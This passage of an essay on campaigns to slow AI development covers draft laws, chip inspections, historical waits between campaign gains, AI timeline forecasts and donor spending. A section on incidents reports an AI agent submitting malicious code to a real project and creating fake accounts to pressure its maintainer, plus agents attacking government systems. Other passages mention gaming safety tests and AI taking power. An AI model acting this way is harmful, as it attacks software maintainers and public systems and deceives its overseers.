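Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, found that a false alarm for the first hurricane had little effect on whether people left before the second.

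False alarms probably damage a campaign's credibility more than a weather service's. People can judge a forecaster by hundreds of routine forecasts, and they know that the forecaster doesn't benefit from frightening them. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to compare with the warnings, and campaigners want money and votes. No experiment has yet shown how many failed AI warnings the public would tolerate.

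### Working rules and their costs

The road experiment supports publishing probabilities, since people can then see in advance that nothing may happen. If nothing has happened by 2037, someone who said "10 per cent by 2036" will have less to explain than someone who said "by 2036". But a number based largely on gut feeling, like ControlAI's estimate of its own chances, may look more precise than it is.

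Campaigners can also use forecasts made by others instead of making their own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Previously, getting a forecast from a team of superforecasters took weeks and cost thousands of dollars. But researchers do not yet know how well AI handles the conditional questions campaigners most need answered, such as whether a treaty would reduce the chance of a disaster. People who distrust AI may also reject AI forecasts about the dangers of AI.

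Recording errors is useful mainly because it improves later forecasts. Todd published his misses and traced them to two mistakes. He had expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace. He had also misread test scores, in which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected both mistakes. Opponents can quote a group's published errors without publishing their own, which makes an honest group look worse than a secretive one, at least for a while. Rather than record an error, Ehrlich described the fall in hunger as a temporary reprieve. When he died, the headline of Nature's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) called him a pioneering ecologist but also mentioned the controversy over his "population bomb".

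Campaigners should also say what would change their minds. A group could promise to lower its estimate of the danger if independent testers spent three years trying and failing to make the most capable systems deceive or disobey their operators. It could name results that would raise the estimate too. However, a company might respond by training its models to pass the tests without making them safer, and some supporters may see the promise as a loss of nerve.

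Many organisers think this much caution weakens mobilisation. A conditional probability is hard to put on a placard, and people rarely give up a Saturday to protest against something that will probably not happen. Ehrlich's experience supports them. He and Anne wanted to call their book *Population, Resources, and Environment*, but Brower and the publisher thought that title too ponderous. Ehrlich came to hate the alarming title that replaced it but admitted that it "worked". After he appeared on *The Tonight Show* in 1970, the book became a bestseller, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act that December. There is no sign that his failed forecasts hindered the law, because Congress passed it long before anyone could check them.

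A campaign that expects governments to decide within a year or two might gain from exaggeration, if it were willing to mislead people and risk bad policy. But if the decision may take longer, the campaign will need the same journalists, politicians and volunteers to listen again after a predicted date has passed. It can still make a short, blunt demand that contains no forecast, such as "Stop building systems that nobody can control."

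## Being ready when politics opens

A blunt demand can win attention, but officials need more than that to act when Kingdon's policy window opens. They need the text of a law or treaty, evidence that the problem is real, and a way to check compliance. They also need colleagues who will sponsor the text and outside experts who can answer objections and redraft clauses within days. The National Woman's Party had much of this when it got the word "sex" into Title VII, as did opponents of nuclear tests in 1992. American climate campaigners are a fuller test because they lost with one prepared bill and won with another, much of which Congress later repealed.

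### The climate bill of 2009

In January 2009 the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large companies and environmental groups, published a blueprint for a national limit on greenhouse gases. Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used much of it in a bill that would have capped total emissions, let companies trade permits, and cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. To win votes from coal states, the sponsors agreed to give away about 85 per cent of the early permits. The House passed the bill on 26 June by 219 to 212.

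The climate bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats held 60 seats for only a few months, and several of their senators came from states that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. Three senators worked on a compromise that offered more offshore drilling to attract Republicans. Then the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, causing the worst oil spill in American history. The spill made the bill less likely to pass because drilling became much harder to offer. The only Republican of the three withdrew that month, and in July the Democratic leaders gave up without holding a vote.

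In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the climate bill's failure on the strategy of environmental groups, which had relied on bargaining with companies in Washington while Republican politicians and voters were turning against them. The groups had no network outside Washington strong enough to push back. Supporters of health reform had built one in 2008, and their bill became law in March 2010. Skocpol thought a future climate bill should return the money from permits to households, so that ordinary people would have a reason to defend it.

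Joseph Romm, a climate blogger and former energy official, replied that Skocpol had let President Obama off too lightly, since he put far more effort into health care. Opponents' lobbying also mattered. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019) that lobbying by both sides cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. Unemployment was close to 10 per cent at the time, and senators from coal states found it hard to vote for a bill that raised energy prices. Skocpol's comparison with health care is useful but covers only two bills, and one of them had the president's full support.

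### How the 2022 law took shape

In 2019 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed replacing more than 40 energy tax breaks with a few credits, including one for any method of generating electricity without emissions. Unlike a cap on emissions, the credits would not visibly charge anyone. Activists had also made climate a priority within the Democratic Party. In November 2018 the Sunrise Movement occupied Nancy Pelosi's office to demand a Green New Deal, a large programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. The Senate rejected a resolution for it by 57 to 0, with most Democrats voting "present". But the party's presidential candidates then competed to offer the best climate plan. Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington state, dropped out early, and some of his staff founded a group to promote his detailed proposals.

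When Democrats won narrow control of Congress, they used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Wyden's credits suited this procedure, whereas a cap on emissions probably would not have. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia rejected a larger package in December 2021 and seemed to end the talks in mid-July 2022, but on 27 July he announced a deal. Within days, three groups of energy modellers estimated that the deal would bring emissions to about 40 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. They could work so quickly because they had spent the previous year modelling earlier versions.

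The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 to 50 on 7 August 2022, and President Biden signed it nine days later. Senator Joe Manchin had changed his mind without a mass movement forcing him to. He won concessions for oil and gas, and his colleagues had a text ready that he could accept.

### The repeals of 2025

Supporters expected the law's economic benefits to protect it from repeal. Companies announced new factories to claim the credits, and most of the investment went to districts with Republican representatives. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits hastily.

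But in July 2025 all of the eighteen still in the House voted for President Trump's budget law, which repealed many of the credits. It ended those for electric cars that September, and to qualify, wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture mostly survived. They had business supporters Republicans wanted to please, while buyers of electric cars had little organised power in the party.

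The procedure that let Democrats pass the law with 51 Senate votes also meant that Republicans needed only 51 to repeal it. The Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed the Senate unanimously, has lasted much longer. Campaigners therefore need more than a drafted bill and enough votes on one day. To keep a law in place, they also need people who would lose something if it were repealed and whom the other party cannot ignore.

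A law to slow AI would have trouble winning support from the people it benefits. Subsidies at least create factories, but a pause mainly prevents things, so few people would notice that they had benefited, while AI companies would notice the cost every day.

### Three texts for AI

Advocates of slowing AI already have several written proposals. The most ambitious is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft treaty from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join, under pressure if necessary.

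In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes five principles for a law covering the most advanced developers. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. In *AI*, a commentary on the proposal, Parekh (2026) explains that government testers or licensed outsiders could block releases and internal training. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and could not pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

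The third text is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before *Politico* published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

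| | MIRI researchers' draft treaty | Amodei's outline | Anthropic's leaked bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations | Training or internal use of a frontier model | Imminent catastrophe of a listed kind |
| Enforcement | Inspections, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of secret projects | Government or licensed testers can block training and release | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
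| Duration | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades | 60 to 90 days' wait for each much stronger model; other duties continue | Court order against a particular model |
| Main objection | No political will, and large benefits forgone | Too slow for some, too costly for small firms for others | Could make a dangerous model harder to stop |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. They drafted it because they think leaders will need a text when that changes.

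Amodei's outline has critics on both sides. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks accuses it of regulatory capture, partly because he thinks the makers of small custom models could not afford the fixed costs. That objection is weaker if the law covers only companies at the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the company that is winning the race help set its speed.

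Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, objects to how little Anthropic has promised to do before any law passes. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations separate current models from a dangerous one. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of the length that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants in law would add 12 to 18 months at most, and less if companies found other ways to make progress in the meantime. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in so close a race, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

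The leaked bill upset many of Anthropic's usual allies, who compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July after releasing their draft in June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the leaked bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The leaked bill would also require a judge to consider the harm of blocking a model, without mentioning the harm of releasing it. It would override several state laws on advanced AI and give the Commerce Department no power to tighten the rules later. Hashim praised its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes the company calling the bill's contents "sensible policies".

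*Politico* published the leaked bill on a Friday. Lawyers at small advocacy groups read it over the weekend and explained its faults in public, and by Tuesday Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state laws. Amodei's November outline is much closer to what the lawyers wanted. It would give the government stronger powers to block models, and it treats federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei had called for tougher rules before the leak, so the criticism does not fully explain the change.

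A list of good rules still needs work before it can function as law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a framework OpenAI published in June, calling it a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". Amodei's outline has the same problem. Congress cannot sensibly require tests by licensed evaluators until some agency has decided what they should test and found enough people to do the testing.

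### Counting chips

A treaty on AI would need some way to catch cheating, as the test ban did. Most proposals rely on tracking hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a few manufacturers and use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, power use and informants.

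Under the MIRI researchers' draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about four years to reach the higher limit, but only two weeks to reach the lower one. Less precise arithmetic would roughly halve both times. So a small hidden cluster could break the approval rule fairly easily, but it could not train a banned model quickly unless it worked with many others.

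Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a monitored building were doing. Thousands of chips usually exchange data constantly during training, and much less when answering users' questions. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which can look much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues propose starting with on-site inspectors and later building tamper-resistant monitors into the chips. Companies and armed forces would worry about spying, as the Soviet government did about test-ban inspectors.

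Software is harder to police. As programmers find better methods, they can build a more capable model with the same number of calculations, so a fixed limit gradually becomes looser. The draft would therefore restrict some research too, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement, because no instrument can detect an idea the way a seismograph detects an explosion. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their scheme would work if governments adopted it at once, but AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

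In Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause sometimes requires trust, and even imperfect inspections could supply some of it. Inspections would not help where a country that is behind still prefers to race because it sees the leader's pause as a chance to catch up.

### When AI agents attacked real systems

In July 2026 an AI agent did the kind of thing campaigners had warned about, though on a small scale. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. It had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the incident is better evidence about how the model behaves without those safeguards than about the product customers use.

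OpenAI also had incidents. One in May involved RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language, and another in June was a breach of an Australian government health portal. In October the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) cites a CBC report that the tactics resembled earlier activity Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, though the firm was not confident about this case. Canada found no sign of a breach.

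The clearest response came from the EU, whose AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The paper attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The incidents had exposed a gap in the law, and officials could start addressing it without waiting for a new law.

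On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. The incidents were only one likely cause of the accord, which also followed Amodei's first essay and months of warnings from employees.

Beijing and Washington agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Like the direct line that the American and Soviet governments created after the Cuban Missile Crisis, it does not limit either side's weapons or research. Beijing and Washington had other reasons to reduce tension that month, so it is hard to say how much the attacks contributed to the agreement.

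Campaigners had proposals ready. The FRONTIER Act was before Congress, Sanders and Casar had a bill for a temporary pause, and the MIRI researchers had proposed a treaty a year earlier. In early September, a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called for laboratories to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. Irreplaceable was less prepared, since its plan leaves agreement on a federal programme until 2027.

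Advocates lacked enough sponsors. The FRONTIER Act had one from each party, but it would not pause anything. Sanders and Casar's bill would impose a pause, but it had no prospect of Republican support. Company leaders are not ideal substitutes for sponsors because lawmakers increasingly regard them as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). A Republican senator willing to introduce a pause bill would probably help more than another well-drafted text.

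### Modified crops in Europe

The event that opens politics may have little to do with the technology. Activists in Europe had questioned genetically modified crops since the 1980s without attracting much interest. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, and the first modified soybeans reached Europe later that year. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. The disease and the cloning made people doubt official assurances about food and genetics, though neither showed that modified crops were dangerous. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

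Several countries quickly banned crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products. In June 1999 five countries said they would block new approvals, which began an unofficial moratorium that lasted several years. By 2018 European farmers grew modified crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

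The researcher who estimated the effect of anti-nuclear protests on Reagan also spent more than 70 hours on this history and consulted six historians. The researcher found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small, theatrical protests, such as one where activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, got a lot of coverage. Campaigners also had Green parties in several governments and a coalition that included farmers, consumers and churches. Most importantly, national governments could act alone, because a 1990 European law already let them provisionally restrict an approved product if they had reason to think it unsafe. Nobody had to draft a new law in a hurry.

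This is encouraging for a movement whose protests draw a few hundred people, but the comparison has limits. Shoppers gained almost nothing from modified crops and could buy something else, whereas many people use AI every day. No government thought that falling behind in modified crops would endanger its security. The researcher concluded in 2023 that AI protesters' main weakness was a lack of political allies, and judged the AI lobby to be no larger than the biotechnology lobby had been. Campaigners have since gained allies, but the AI lobby has also grown. American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Leading the Future raised nearly as much in six months.

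### Laws made in a crisis

Many scientists consider Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops a mistake. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Governments can keep rules they adopted in alarm for decades after the reason for them has weakened. An AI law written in the week after an attack might ban the wrong thing, such as the open publication of small models, without restricting the largest companies.

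Opponents also prepare texts in advance. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001, and the act included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. Legislators uneasy about the speed insisted that 16 provisions expire at the end of 2005. An expiry date only gives critics a second chance to object, however, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent.

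After an AI disaster, companies could offer to accept modest duties under a federal law in exchange for cancelling stricter state rules. Hashim fears that passing a weak bill now would prevent a stronger one later. If the disaster were an attack by a foreign system, Congress might decide to speed up American AI. Campaigners for slowing AI would need to decide beforehand which compromises to oppose, because a bill that looks like progress is hard to resist in an emergency.

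Advocates also have to avoid seeming pleased by a crisis. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, said in November 2008 that "you never want a serious crisis to go to waste", and opponents of Obama's policies quoted it against him for years. A group that produces a bill the morning after people have died may look as if it had been hoping for the deaths. It can reduce that risk by publishing the bill and arguing for it long before anything goes wrong, and by letting victims and investigators speak first when something does. But while it waits, opponents may put forward a bill of their own.

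## Whether AI allows time for a long campaign

Waiting for an opening makes sense only if one can come in time. The most serious objection to learning from earlier movements is that they had decades, while AI campaigners may have a year or two. The National Woman's Party could lose in the Senate in 1946 and win something in 1964 because Congress still had the power to change the law. If AI escapes human control in 2028, a group that has kept its members together for a revival in the 2040s will have wasted its effort.

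### How long earlier campaigns waited

The table measures the time from a major loss to the next major gain on a related issue.

| Loss | Next major gain | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Congress approves the Hetch Hetchy dam, 1913 | Congress leaves out the Echo Park dam, 1956 | 43 |
| Senate rejects the Equal Rights Amendment, 1946 | Civil Rights Act covers sex discrimination, 1964 | 18 |
| Baruch Plan stalls, 1946 | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 11 |
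| States start withdrawing support for world federation, 1950 | None | 76 so far |
| Moratorium on nuclear tests collapses, 1961 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 2 |
| That treaty leaves out underground tests, 1963 | UN endorses a complete test ban, 1996 | 33 |
| Senate sets aside the nuclear freeze, 1983 | American-Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | 4 |
| Senate rejects the complete test ban, 1999 | None | 27 so far |
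| Climate bill dies in the Senate, 2010 | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 12 |

The median length of the seven waits that ended was 12 years. Including the two that have not ended raises the median to 18. Even that is probably too low for movements in general, because historians seldom write about movements that never recovered.

The figures also depend on what counts as a gain. The Sierra Club waited 43 years to save a comparable place from a dam, but only three years for the creation of the National Park Service. Some gains were much smaller than the campaigners' losses, and campaigners did not cause all the gains.

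Only two of the waits lasted less than ten years, and both ended when the leaders of two rival governments wanted an agreement. AI campaigners have recovered more quickly once, when California passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, but they succeeded by asking for less.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

Three forecasts from November 2026 give very different dates, partly because they measure different things.

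| Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Match or beat the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, count the first of these as reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

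In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) forecasts something broader than AI research and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the 2040 date in a podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That date is a median, so Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it. Full automation presumably includes physical work, which makes it a harder test than the other two.

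The 13-year gap between the first and last dates therefore makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In the same discussion, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project both estimated the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent.

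They disagree mainly about how far AI can improve itself without more chips. Better AI could find more efficient ways to use the existing chips, which would produce better AI still, and so on. Erdil doubts this cycle would last long enough to compress ten years of progress into six months. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large models. Lambert thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models fundamentally different. Patel is more impressed by AI's recent results in mathematics. AI companies mostly need to know whether a new method works, not why, so Patel expects tireless trial and error to be even more valuable to them than to mathematicians.

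The 2027 forecast relies heavily on one estimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues' own methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

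Their forecasts have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo still gave AI only an even chance of replacing the best AI researchers before 2029. A forecast that shifts this far in three months could shift back, although Todd found that most recent forecasters had expected too little progress.

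Campaigners need a different date from these, the "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change what happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says this could come months or years after a capability arrives, and thinks humanity could realistically pass it in 2027 but probably won't.

### Which losses campaigners can reverse

Congress can pass a bill it once rejected, and a president can reissue an order that a predecessor revoked. Such defeats still cause delay, and companies keep building in the meantime. A government could later close a data centre, but its owners and customers would have reason to object. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also makes a treaty harder to verify, because chips may spread to more places and come from more suppliers.

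A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Training them took about four and five times as much computation, respectively, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow. The treaty could prevent more powerful successors but could not remove the existing copies. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, points out that later techniques might make released weights more dangerous without another expensive training run. But running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, which governments could still monitor.

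Theft could have a similar effect. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the most advanced system, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

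A permanent loss of human control would be worse than any of these because it would end the campaign, whereas the Sierra Club still had other valleys to defend after it lost Hetch Hetchy. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-driven unemployment, war and terrorism, but they see no way to recover once AI has taken power permanently.

Opponents of a slowdown can point to irreversible losses too, since a late cure cannot help people who have already died. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of individual people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, partly because superintelligence might greatly improve or extend their lives.

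### Slowing down after AI matches human experts

Campaigners could still succeed after AI matched the best human researchers. Companies would have to decide how much computing power to give it and whether to let it design its successor, and governments could restrict both. Amodei's proposal to wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one is meant for this stage.

Some people think the best time to slow down is after AI reaches human level but before it is fully deployed. In many of Bostrom's models, the best strategy is to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly. Researchers could then study the system they are worried about, and perhaps use it to help make later ones safe. Bostrom adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

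But a pause would probably be harder to arrange at that stage. The AI would be worth a lot of money, and researchers might not be able to trust its help with safety. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they think superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American-Chinese agreement that did not bind other countries might provide a couple of years. A late slowdown could still be useful, but negotiators would have little time to draft its terms.

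The time available also depends partly on the campaign. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, so every delay that campaigners win gives them longer to seek the next one. But publicising a very early date might shorten the time they have. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first, so a warning about 2027 could make a rival government hurry.

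### What a donor should do with the money

Suppose a donor can give money to a slowdown campaign now or hold it for later. If the decisive period is short, say two years, money given now is worth 1 and money held is worth nothing. If the period is long, money given now is worth only 0.3, because much of its effect fades before the important decisions are made, and money held is worth an unknown amount, *r*.

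If the chance of a short period is 50 per cent, spending now is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65. Holding the money is worth 0.5 × *r*, so holding is better only if *r* is more than 1.3. At 80 per cent, spending now is worth 0.86 and holding is worth 0.2 × *r*, so *r* has to be more than 4.3. At 20 per cent, *r* only has to be more than 0.55.

Investment returns could plausibly produce an *r* of 1.3. If *r* would otherwise be 1 and money grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, *r* passes 1.3 within six years but takes about 30 years to reach 4.3. A donor who thinks a short period is 80 per cent likely therefore needs a much better reason to wait than investment returns, such as expecting a later campaign to be several times more effective.

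The figures of 1 and 0.3 are invented, and the model omits several things that could change the answer. A donor can save money but not volunteers, who may leave if their group closes. Spending now can recruit people who donate later, or win a delay that lengthens the period. It can also do harm, for example by provoking a backlash.

The model also assumes that every dollar is equally useful, so splitting the money is never better than both spending it all and holding it all. In practice the first organiser in a city probably achieves more than the tenth. The next table assumes that doubling a campaign's effect takes four times the spending, and that *r* is 1.3.

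| Chance of a short period | Spend everything now | Hold everything | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The even split does well at all three probabilities, which is useful to a donor who cannot choose between Erdil's view and Kokotajlo's. But the result depends on small sums being relatively effective. If a campaign achieves almost nothing below a certain size, splitting a small budget could be the worst choice.

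In more detailed models, the best strategy is to spend gradually. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent. A fund that spent 35 per cent of its remaining capital each year would use up 58 per cent in two years, ignoring investment returns. In a simpler model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate is 5 per cent a year for the first decade if human-level AI is expected within ten years, and nothing for 50 years if the median forecast is a century away. Neither model was designed for political campaigns, which may have to spend heavily before a particular vote.

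### Spend now, build for decades, or do both

Spending everything now makes sense for someone confident in the 2027 forecast. The money could pay for lobbying, advertising and large protests while Congress is considering bills on advanced AI. But if AI advances more slowly, campaigners could reach 2030 with no staff and a failed prediction to explain.

Campaigners who find Erdil's date more convincing might sensibly build for decades. They would put money into training, local groups and a reserve, and would avoid exhausting their volunteers. If the decisive period is short, most of this work will come too late. Even Irreplaceable's plan to pass a law in 2029 may be too slow if the AI Futures Project is right.

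Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback when nothing decisive happens that year. This favours starting with work that is useful in either case. A drafted bill could pass in 2027 or 2035, and a local group that pays its own costs can organise a protest now and still exist later. The remaining effort would be split between work that is mostly useful now, such as television advertising, and preparation for later, such as building an endowment.

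Some groups could spend everything on the next two years while others kept a reserve, so no group would have to divide its own budget. A group as short of money as PauseAI can hardly save for 2040, so larger institutions or individual donors would have to hold the reserve.

Donors who hold money in reserve would also have to decide when to release it. Cook and Corlouer's model allows for a "fire alarm", a signal of when human-level AI will arrive that comes early enough for funders to spend what they have left. Real evidence is more ambiguous. The AI Futures Project came to expect automated research in 2027 because of METR's estimate, but three weeks later Erdil still gave 2040 for full automation. A donor could instead choose a trigger beforehand, such as AI leading half of the research at a major company. By Anthropic's own figures, which Patel cites, the share of its research led by Claude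 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to more than 26 per cent in August, so a donor using that trigger might not hold the money for long.
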